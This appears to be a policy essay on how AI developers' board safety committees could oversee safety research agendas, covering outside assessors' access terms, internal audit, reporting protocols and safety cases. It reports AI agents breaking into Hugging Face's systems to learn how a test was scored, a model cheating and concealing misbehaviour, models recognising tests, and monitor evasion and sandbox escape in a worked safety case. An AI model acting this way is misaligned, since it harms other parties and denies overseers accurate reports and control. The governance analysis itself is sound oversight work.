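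Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chief executive gains 3 from good advice and loses 10 from losing control of a decision. With a friendly board, candour raises the chance of being overruled by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 1, so the chief executive talks. With a tough board, it raises the chance by 50 points, an expected loss of 5, so the chief executive keeps quiet. The tough board therefore knows less and may be worse at both advising and monitoring. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendlier to management.

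Evidence on expertise is more encouraging. In *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (2015), Cong Wang, Fei Xie and Min Zhu studied independent directors of listed American companies who had experience in the company's industry. Companies with such directors on the audit committee manipulated their reported earnings less. Those with more of them on the pay committee overpaid their chief executives less, and those with more on the full board were quicker to replace a chief executive who performed badly. These companies chose their own directors, so we can be less sure than in the Sarbanes-Oxley study that the experts caused the difference.

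None of these numbers apply to a safety research agenda. Profit is a poor measure of a committee that may have to delay a profitable release, and a committee could lower the share price by doing its job well. The number of analysts who follow a company is also a poor measure of how hard its alignment research is to understand.

The model's reasoning about information applies much better here. Even researchers find it hard to learn about a company's safety research from outside. Managers who tell the committee about a failing research line risk a delayed release, so they have the same reason to hold back as the chief executive in the model. The model probably overstates the problem at OpenAI, because the committee can also use outside information. The lesson is to make information easier for the committee to get, which doesn't require friendlier directors.

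The results on expertise are harder to apply. An experienced director can check earnings against accounting rules, but there is no rule for how many researchers should work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. An expert's opinion on that is worth having, but another expert may hold the opposite one. In most industries a company can also find retired executives who no longer have a stake in its methods, but AI safety is too young to have many. US antitrust law also generally bars a competitor's directors and officers from joining the board.

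### Experts, staff or a panel

A board can give its committee technical judgement by appointing expert directors. It can also appoint lay directors, who have no research background, and give them a paid technical staff or a standing panel of outside experts.

Expert directors are the cheapest to pay, since a director's fee is small by the standards of this industry. They can also ask follow-up questions in the meeting and notice when an answer doesn't make sense. But they are hard to find, because few people qualify and most have conflicts of interest that exclude them from some discussions. They also have little time, and a professor who attends a few meetings a month can't read a company's internal research in depth. This design typically fails when the lay members defer to the one or two experts instead of forming their own views, and the committee adopts the experts' blind spots.

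A technical staff could work on the agenda every day. Its members could read the experiments, talk to junior researchers and find the lines of research that management dropped. Assuming each researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing power, a staff of five would cost $5 million, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode seemed to have something similar in mind in 2025, when he was "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's committee, particularly if it could hire staff, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

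Staff can also lack independence. A young researcher who spends two years checking OpenAI's work may want a job there afterwards, and won't be keen to annoy the people who would hire her. Decent pay, a ban on joining the developer for a year or two and a budget outside management's control would help. Lay directors also can't easily tell good staff from bad, so the staff may end up making the judgements that directors sign. Only some expertise on the committee itself would help with this.

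A standing panel offers the widest range of views. Its members don't need to be free of every conflict, because the committee can choose different people for different questions, including some who dislike the company's overall approach. Eight people working 20 days a year each at $5,000 a day would cost $800,000 a year. The logic of Adams and Ferreira's model also suggests that researchers may speak more freely to a panel that can't halt a release, although they will be less candid if they know the panel passes everything they say directly to a committee that can.

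Expert panels tend to see what the company prepares for them, and then to write a report that every member can sign. A recommendation like "the company should consider further investment in interpretability" would give the committee almost no information. If the members disagree openly, lay directors have to decide which expert to believe.

The best arrangement for an agenda review is probably two expert directors from different parts of the field, some lay directors, and a small staff that works for all of them. The experts can judge the staff's work, the staff can find information the experts have no time to look for, and the lay directors can ask why a project that was urgent last year has disappeared from the agenda. The committee could then call a panel for a single hard question instead of keeping a permanent one. OpenAI already has the right mix of directors, so its committee would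 benefit more from a staff than from a third expert. A staff is more important for Anthropic's committee, which has only two members and so has less room for a mix.

### Borrowing from Meta's Oversight Board

Some people think a company needs an oversight body outside its own board. Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to rule on whether the company was right to remove posts or leave them up. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) draw on their experience as members in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They argue that an independent body must be able to make decisions that bind the company and to require public answers to its other recommendations. The body must also, in their view, control its own membership and have funding that the company can't take back. They want members to serve fixed, staggered terms and to lose their seats only for cause.

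The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos call the Board a work in progress. They are more critical of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, objecting that its trustees serve only one-year terms and that shareholders can override it.

OpenAI's committee does fairly well on binding decisions, since it can halt a release, though it can't order a change in research priorities. It does less well on funding. The committee belongs to the Foundation, which is legally separate from the company but holds most of its wealth as a stake in it, worth about $130 billion in October 2025. A decision that hurts OpenAI's share price therefore also hurts the Foundation. The committee also doesn't control its own membership. Its members are directors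 of the Foundation, and Altman sits on the Foundation's board.

The committee also does badly on openness. Yoshino and Lemos want decisions published with reasons, but Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Some secrecy about an unreleased model's weaknesses is reasonable, but nobody outside can judge how the committee uses its power.

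There are good reasons not to copy the Oversight Board wholesale. It decides individual cases against written standards, and Yoshino and Lemos rightly say that a credible body needs standards the company can't change at its convenience. A research agenda has neither cases to decide nor settled standards to apply. A wrong ruling on a post also does limited damage, but a mistaken binding order to move 50 researchers could waste a year.

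A company can also keep its most important choices away from such a body. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on speech. In April, the Oversight Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. The 75% adoption rate is therefore a poor measure of the Board's influence over strategy, which makes up most of a safety research agenda.

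A body that picks its own successors is hard for management to capture, but it is equally hard for anyone to correct if it becomes complacent or develops a fixed idea about which research matters. Even irrevocable funding eventually runs out, and then the company decides whether to provide more. Yoshino and Lemos ask for members from diverse geographies and cultures, which makes sense for judging speech in dozens of countries, but their tests leave out technical competence, so a body could pass them all and still be unable to follow a presentation about chain-of-thought monitoring.

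A developer could adopt the more useful parts without creating an outside body. It could appoint committee members for fixed terms of, say, four years, let the board remove them only for cause, and set the staff's budget several years ahead. These protections would matter most to a member like Christiano, who may have to tell the board that his former colleagues are working on the wrong problem.

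## Outside sources and how they reach the committee

Even a well-chosen committee will learn most of what it knows about the research agenda from other people. They could be assessors on contract or embedded in the company, government institutes, investigators who arrive after something has gone wrong, academic critics, or the company's own researchers. Current staff are an awkward source because management directs them, but a researcher who talks to a director in private may reveal more than any outsider could find. For each source, the committee needs to know what access the source had, who paid for the work, and who could change the report before the directors saw it.

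### Assessors on contract

Until recently, developers mostly brought in outsiders after training, close to a model's launch, as TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* notes. By then, the research choices that shaped the model may be a year or two old. The results also tend to concern only that model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a typical case, a test of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (secretly working against its developer) than the comparison models. A director could not learn from this result what OpenAI is studying in case the next model is worse.

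Contracts for outside reviews often exclude broader questions. In one review for OpenAI, METR (2025) examined how the company had tested whether a malicious actor could retrain its open model, gpt-oss-120b, to make it dangerous. METR calls the scope "intentionally narrow", and OpenAI's guidelines specified which recommendations would count as relevant. METR's 17 recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and to its Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who recommend safeguards. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public post. Management had therefore both set the question and approved the text that a committee relying on the post would have read.

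The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says one function of outside assessment is to confirm that a developer did its own assessments properly and drew sound conclusions. That is useful, but the assessor starts from the risks the developer has already decided to assess.

Contracted assessors sometimes comment on research choices. When METR (2026) assessed Sol, it reported that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed this behaviour, and gave the company credit for monitoring its internal use of models, telling METR about incidents, and not training against the chain of thought. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions, and the decision to avoid it is a research choice as much as a safeguard. But METR's opinion was a by-product of a test, and it rested partly on incidents that OpenAI had chosen to share.

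An assessor can say more about the agenda if the developer shares internal information. For a review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Interviews would help most in an agenda review, because an assessor can ask employees what they have stopped working on. METR (2026) later reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the unredacted text and judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for what it removed from the public version.

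OpenAI pays assessors in cash or subsidised computing power and doesn't tie payment to the results, according to a summary of its policy by the marketing firm Stan Ventures. METR has said in the past that developers don't pay it for evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. But even an assessor who takes no money depends on the developer to invite it back. A committee that hires its own assessor reduces this dependence, but doesn't remove it while management controls access to the models.

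A contracted assessor can compare the company with other developers, which nobody inside the company can do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR internal models and non-public information, and METR prepared a private report for each company. A director at one of these companies has no other easy way to learn whether its safety research is unusual. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and a committee could ask management for its company's private report.

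### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so developers can't threaten their income, but developers can end the institutes' access because the arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign agreements with CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The access can be extensive. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that, for the British institute's work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave it internal policies, non-public models and versions with some protections removed, and met with it weekly.

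People who see this much over several months could probably judge which threats OpenAI's research neglects, especially if they also work with its rivals. But they work for a government and have no obligation to OpenAI's directors. They may not be allowed to share what they learned from another company or from intelligence agencies, and their government may decide what they publish. A committee can still ask to meet them and insist on receiving whatever they send to management.

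### OpenAI's four agreements

The four agreements that OpenAI announced on November 16, 2026 give outsiders earlier access. ITPro reports that the embedded assessors can examine checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI decides separately what each assessor needs, so the terms vary a lot.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
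|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, flagged behaviour, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second study of its monitor still under discussion | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
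| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, safety case documents and approved researchers | Findings, except results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internal workings | Internal models and systems, with no detailed public list | What it learns, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

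Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims, which thezvi quotes: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

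The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may still say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

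These rules are a bigger obstacle for an agenda review than for a test of safeguards. If a researcher tells Apollo that the monitor missed something, Apollo can check the records. But there may be no record to check if she says that her team gave up on a promising method because it lost its computing budget. The restriction on publishing such remarks has some justification, since an employee may be misinformed, but keeping them from the board would be much harder to justify.

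Transluce's work is the most relevant to the research agenda, because a gap in a company's evaluations may point to a problem nobody there is studying. Its first assessment lasts only six weeks, but Transluce and OpenAI intend to add about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how evaluation results affect decisions to release models. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR proposed. Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may be very valuable, but a committee should treat it mainly as help for management.

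Accounts of the agreements don't mention any report going directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The White House accord says the committee is to receive auditors' reports but doesn't specify whether management can edit them first. A full report can contain much more than an edited one. After METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitor in the summer, OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA. Directors who read only the summary would have known little more than the public. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

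Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and the agreements clearly fall short of that. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. thezvi is glad the work is happening, but points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Both criticisms seem right, but the agreements are still an improvement on testing a finished model a few weeks before launch.

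### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic offered METR better terms a month earlier. On October 15 it announced that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

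CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove only information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic has three tiers of outside assessors, and only METR has reached the top one so far. Assessors on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission.

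This kind of access suits an agenda review much better than OpenAI's. For example, Anthropic retired its roadmap's alignment goal four days after the announcement, and a METR researcher with a desk in the building could ask the alignment team why. At OpenAI, an assessor with a similar question would need an approved employee to answer it and would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish the answer.

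Employees may not share customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture with METR. Anthropic has obvious commercial reasons to protect its designs, but some designs could make a model's reasoning impossible to read, which is why outside experts worried about looped Transformers. If Anthropic were considering such a design, METR might not find out in time to say that research on monitoring should change. Directors have no such restriction, so they could ask about it themselves.

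Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the state and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. News reports don't mention a direct channel from METR to Anthropic's board, though directors could easily set one up.

### Assurance levels

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale for comparing such arrangements. In January 2026, Brundage and more than 30 researchers and governance experts set out four "AI Assurance Levels", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. At Level 1, the lowest, outsiders do limited testing with restricted access to models, which roughly matches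 current practice. Level 4, the highest, is "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough for countries to base an international agreement on it.

Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are probably close to Level 1. METR's access at Anthropic seems to go further, but it is far short of what a treaty would need because Anthropic can exclude whole categories of information.

A level describes how far people can trust an audit's conclusion, not whether the auditor asked the right question. Even a Level 4 audit of OpenAI's monitor would still be a controls review. An agenda review probably needs less verification than a treaty, because much of the disagreement is about judgement. But the committee needs to be sure of a few basic facts, such as how many people work on each research line.

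AVERI depends on donations, including some from employees of leading AI companies, and had raised $7.5 million at its launch. Brundage also expects insurers and large customers to start demanding audits. Those audits would give committees reports requested by someone other than the developer, although an insurer would mostly care about losses it might have to cover.

### What the Hugging Face investigators added

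In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident, and credits their report with showing the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, and concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

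OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, so it is hard to tell exactly how much the public would have learned without the outsiders. Readers could at least compare OpenAI's account with one by people outside the company who had seen the same records. OpenAI may also have been more forthcoming because it knew the other report was coming.

The investigation also suggests priorities for the agenda. If agents break into another company to learn how a test is scored, research on why models pursue scores so single-mindedly looks more urgent. The investigators' difficulties pointed to another gap. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said there were no good ways of understanding or overseeing what AI agents are doing, and why, when many of them work together. A committee that heard this could ask management who was working on the problem, which few routine tests of a single model would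 have revealed.

The investigation had serious limits. It involved three people, who at first had two days at OpenAI and ended up with six. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The misbehaviour the investigators found and checked is therefore much better evidence than their failure to find anything else.

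Public authorities can also investigate, and unlike METR, they don't need an invitation. ITPro reports that California alleges in its lawsuit that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet, but if the number is even roughly right, a committee should ask which of the 80 incidents it had heard about and whether any of them changed what the company studies.

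### Critics without access

Academic critics need only the developer's publications and released models. Universities, foundations and sometimes AI developers fund their work, and the developer normally cannot edit it. These critics are well placed to notice which problems the developer has never mentioned. Published surveys of research priorities can help the committee find critics who disagree with the developer's approach.

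Outsiders can learn a surprising amount from public records. Kolter had declined to tell a reporter whether OpenAI's committee had ever halted a release, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found the answer in his testimony at a trial involving Altman. The committee had formally requested a delay twice, and at other times its requests for more data had held up a model.

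Court records rarely cover research, however, and critics often can't tell how a company got a good result. According to TecnoAndroid, John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies whether models resist being shut down, says that when a model does well on a test of this, outsiders need training data and logs to tell whether the developer trained it to do so. If the developer did, the problem may remain unsolved, and research that management considers finished should continue. The committee could show the relevant records to one or two critics in confidence. These critics would see less than an embedded assessor but might be more willing to say that the whole approach is wrong.

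### Staff and the three dismissals

Researchers inside the company know which projects are failing and which ideas management turned down. They need no extra access, but management pays and can dismiss them. Former employees can speak more freely, within their confidentiality agreements, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly and some have grievances.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who knew a lot about its agenda. Tomek Korbak had co-written its safety strategy, worked on why monitorability had dropped in Astra-class models, and been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led its programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, worked on alignment evaluations and monitorability.

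On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's committee and two other OpenAI bodies. They asked the company to honour its promise of embedded assessors, to let safety researchers speak openly with each other and with outside organisations, and not to go ahead with developments that would make models harder to monitor. The last request bears directly on the research agenda and came from people who had worked on the problem. A committee ought to hear such views while the researchers still work at the company.

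Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was the concerns he had raised about monitorability. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her over her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

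OpenAI replied that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement to NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, it said they had violated policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. A research leader told staff that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. In November, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, but on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

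Neither side has proved its case in public. OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was, and the researchers say nobody explained it to them. *The Wall Street Journal*, which thezvi quotes, reported that the allegations involved confidential information shared with an outside safety organisation. That fits with what Korbak and Balesni say they heard, but doesn't show whether they broke a rule. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but according to the letter, the company was still writing them during the Hugging Face investigation. It is also unclear whether the committee has examined the evidence.

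Even if OpenAI is entirely right, the dismissals make staff a less reliable source. Its remaining researchers don't know what the three did wrong, so they are safest telling outsiders as little as possible. Talking to directors doesn't seem to offer much protection either. The letter says Balesni had discussed his work on preserving monitorability across companies with board members and senior executives. thezvi also cites the earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board.

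### Internal audit

A researcher with a concern needs somewhere to take it other than her manager or the press. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a solution that most listed companies already have. Internal auditors are employees who check how well a company manages its risks. They are organisationally independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

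Schuett applies the Three Lines Model, a standard way of dividing responsibility for risk, to AI developers. The first line would be the teams that build and release models, which are responsible for the risks. The second line is made up of safety and risk specialists, who help and challenge those teams. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the company's main work and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

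Internal auditors could be very useful in an agenda review because they work inside the company all year. If management tells the directors that a team has 30 people and a certain amount of computing power, the auditors can check. They can also find out what happened to a research line that disappeared from the agenda. Schuett suggests that they could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers too, which would give a researcher like Korbak a formal way to reach the board without going through the managers he disagrees with.

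Schuett also warns that internal audit slows people down, that management can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. The last problem is the most serious here. Somebody trained to examine risk controls can establish that a team lost half its staff in March, but probably can't judge whether the team's method was worth continuing. The committee would still need its expert members or an outside assessor for that. The research Schuett cites links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, so it provides little evidence about whether auditors improve research decisions.

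The accord already requires its signatories to form an internal team to check their controls. If a company made this team report to the board committee and let only the committee dismiss the team's head, it would have most of an internal audit function at little extra cost. The committee would also need to have the team check the facts about the research agenda.

### A reporting protocol

Suppose a committee wants to know whether its company has a credible replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring. It should write the question, choose the assessor and pay from its own budget. Management can object to a person over a conflict of interest or a security problem, but has to do so in writing, and the committee decides. By contrast, Mother Jones reports that under the November agreements, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams.

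The assessor then sends the complete report to the committee and to management on the same day. Management gets perhaps two weeks to correct mistakes and disagree in a separate document, but can't change the report itself. Drafts should also go to both at the same time, because a manager who sees a draft first can persuade the assessor to soften a conclusion. If the assessor changes its mind after a conversation with management, the committee should be able to see what changed and ask why.

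Next, the directors meet the assessor with no managers in the room. They should ask what the assessor wanted to see and didn't get, whom it wanted to talk to, and what it would have studied given a free choice. They should hold similar meetings with the head of internal audit and with several researchers, including junior ones, whom the committee picks itself. A fixed schedule for these meetings helps because it lets researchers talk privately with a director without attracting the attention that a request would.

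Employees also need a written rule allowing them to speak to the committee, its staff or its assessors about safety research, including confidential matters, without telling their managers. Before the company dismisses anyone who has done so in the past year, it should show the committee its evidence, and the committee can have an outside lawyer check it. The company could still dismiss people who leak its secrets, which it must be able to do. These rules might have helped both sides in October. If OpenAI's evidence is as strong as the company claims, an independent lawyer could have confirmed this without publishing any of it. If the evidence is weak, the committee could have found out before the three researchers lost their jobs.

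A company has good reason to keep parts of a report from the public, since attackers could use a description of a monitor's weaknesses and rivals could copy a model's design. But directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality, so the committee should get the complete report, except for details it doesn't need, such as customers' personal data. A member with a conflict of interest, such as a stake in a company that sells related services, shouldn't receive the sections that conflict affects.

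CNA notes that developers also worry that assessors could carry secrets to a competitor. Ordinary precautions can guard against this. When researchers from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitor, they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. On its own systems, METR (2026) allows only approved devices to access most services and lets researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Directors could read sensitive reports under similar rules.

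Management should be able to remove material from the public version only if it falls into categories that management and the committee agreed on before the work began. The assessor should be free to say how much was removed and whether it agrees with the cuts, as METR can at Anthropic. The committee should compare the two versions before the company publishes, and object if the cuts make the findings look better than they are.

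## Turning the agenda into claims that can be checked

Suppose management follows the mandate and hands over the full agenda, a list of 40 projects, each with a title, a headcount and some papers. The directors still can't tell whether the agenda is any good. They can't learn from a title like "chain-of-thought monitorability" what the team hopes to establish, when the company needs to know it, or what the company will do if the answer is no.

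The papers don't help much either. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October called on it to keep its models monitorable, and its research leaders replied that monitorability had long been a core part of their programme. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they cited a publication on measuring it, a set of tests they had released, Astra's system card and many blog posts, and said the company continued to invest "significant resources". This is real work, but a director who read all of it wouldn't know whether enough people were working on a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, or whether they would finish before the company needed one.

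Gaps in a research agenda are hard to find from a list of its projects. Directors who read a list of 40 projects won't notice that nobody is studying how large groups of AI agents behave together, unless they already know that somebody should. The committee should instead ask what each line of research would allow the company to claim, and which decisions depend on that claim.

### The research-line record

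The head of each research line could answer these questions in a one-page record with seven fields. The example below covers research on monitors that read a model's internal activity, one of the ideas Pachocki mentions. The developer and its numbers are imaginary.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Risk addressed | The next model works against the developer without writing anything down, so the chain-of-thought monitor has nothing to flag |
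| Claim the work would support | A monitor that reads internal activity catches at least 90% of sabotage attempts that leave no written trace |
| Assumption | Models that researchers train to misbehave look the same inside as models that start misbehaving on their own |
| People and computing power | Eight researchers and 2% of the company's research computing power |
| Date the company needs the result | June 1, 2027, when the next large training run starts |
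| Result that counts as failure | The monitor catches less than 70% by March 1 or less than 90% by June 1, or adds more than 30% to the cost of running the model |
| Decision that then changes | The company postpones the run until some other monitor meets the target |

The assumption is often the most useful field for a director. If the assumption in the example is wrong, even a 95% catch rate on planted misbehaviour means very little. A director doesn't need to understand the method to ask how the team knows the assumption holds, and an academic critic could comment on it without access to the model.

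The date is when the company needs the result, which may be long before the team expects to have it. The committee can quickly find such a gap by asking for both dates. If the training run starts in June and the researchers expect to finish in December, the company has to add people, delay the run or find another safeguard.

The team should define failure before the work starts, because afterwards researchers can describe almost any result as promising. The definition should also cover running costs, because a developer might never use a monitor that catches everything but doubles those costs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors.

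The last field stops the others from becoming a formality. OpenAI came close to filling it in when, in August 2026, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a high score.) The decision depended on research, but OpenAI didn't specify in the statement how much evidence would be enough. With a record written beforehand, the directors could have compared the evidence with a target chosen without pressure to restart.

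### Starting from the decision

Even forty good records could leave out research the company needs. To find what is missing, the committee can start from a decision the company wants to make and work backwards to the research that would justify it. A safety case has this structure. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so a developer can write a safety case for a training run.

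The author begins with the claim that the company may train or release a certain model under stated conditions, and asks what would have to be true for that claim to hold. Each answer becomes a sub-claim, which the author breaks down the same way until the resulting claims are small enough to test. The author then marks whether each of these rests on evidence the company already has or on research it hasn't done yet. Every claim that depends on unfinished research should have a research-line record, and if one is missing, the committee has found a gap.

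A developer can sketch a safety case long before the model exists. In 2024 Anthropic did this for a hypothetical model, assuming that tests couldn't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, or that it could underperform on purpose and undermine monitoring. Such a case contains little evidence, but it shows what evidence the developer will need, which is the subject of an agenda review.

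### A small safety case

Suppose the imaginary developer wants to claim that it can safely run three months of reinforcement learning on its next model, in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) with no internet access. It makes three arguments. The model is unlikely to make a serious attempt to work against the developer (A). If the model does try, the developer will notice and stop it (B). If the developer doesn't notice, the sandbox will prevent serious harm outside it (C). The table breaks these arguments into six smaller claims. Three of them (A1, A2 and B1) are adapted from claims that Apollo is testing at OpenAI.

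| Sub-claim | Support today | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A1. The training tasks don't reward subversion | Reviews of the tasks and of earlier runs | Evidence |
| A2. Strong tests don't draw out subversion | Good results, but the model sometimes realises it is in a test | Partly on unfinished research |
| B1. Subversion leaves traces that a monitor can read | Good results for the current model, which writes down more than the next one may | Unfinished research |
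| B2. The monitor flags those traces | A controls review that planted visible misbehaviour | Evidence |
| B3. Staff stop the run in time | Drills and records of past alerts | Evidence |
| C1. The sandbox holds | Attempts to break out by the strongest current models | Evidence for current models only |

OpenAI's experience suggests that these marks are realistic. A2 is weaker than good test results would suggest. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways its existing tests hadn't captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. Its models also increasingly notice when they are being tested, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of an OpenAI post. According to the same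 summary, OpenAI warns that the evidence for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for the next. C1 therefore needs updating for every new model, as do A2 and B1.

B3 is easier to check because a controls review can time both steps. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

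The chance of serious harm depends heavily on B1, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model makes one serious attempt during the run, a 5% chance that the sandbox fails to contain it, and staff stop everything the monitor flags. If the monitor catches 93 of every 100 harmful acts, as it did at first in the earlier example, the chance of serious harm is 0.10 × 0.07 × 0.05, or about 1 in 2,900. If fewer acts leave a trace and the monitor catches only 49, the chance is 0.10 × 0.51 × 0.05, or about 1 in 400.

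This multiplication assumes that the monitor and the sandbox fail independently, and they probably don't. A model clever enough to hide from a monitor is likely to be better than average at escaping a sandbox. If the sandbox fails half the time against such a model, the chance of serious harm rises to 0.10 × 0.51 × 0.50, or about 1 in 40. The case therefore needs a seventh sub-claim, that a model able to evade the monitor still can't escape the sandbox.

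The committee can now compare the case with the agenda. B1 has a record, the one on monitors that read internal activity. A2 needs one on tests that models don't recognise, and C1 needs one on how to test a sandbox against a model stronger than any the company has. There may well be nobody working on the seventh claim, because the monitoring team studies monitors and the security team studies sandboxes. A director would be very unlikely to find this sort of gap by reading a list of projects.

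Some projects on the agenda won't support any of the seven claims but may support a claim in another of the company's cases. Research on preventing misuse by customers, for example, belongs in a separate case for the model's release. If a project doesn't support a claim in any of the company's cases, the committee should ask what it is for.

### What developers publish

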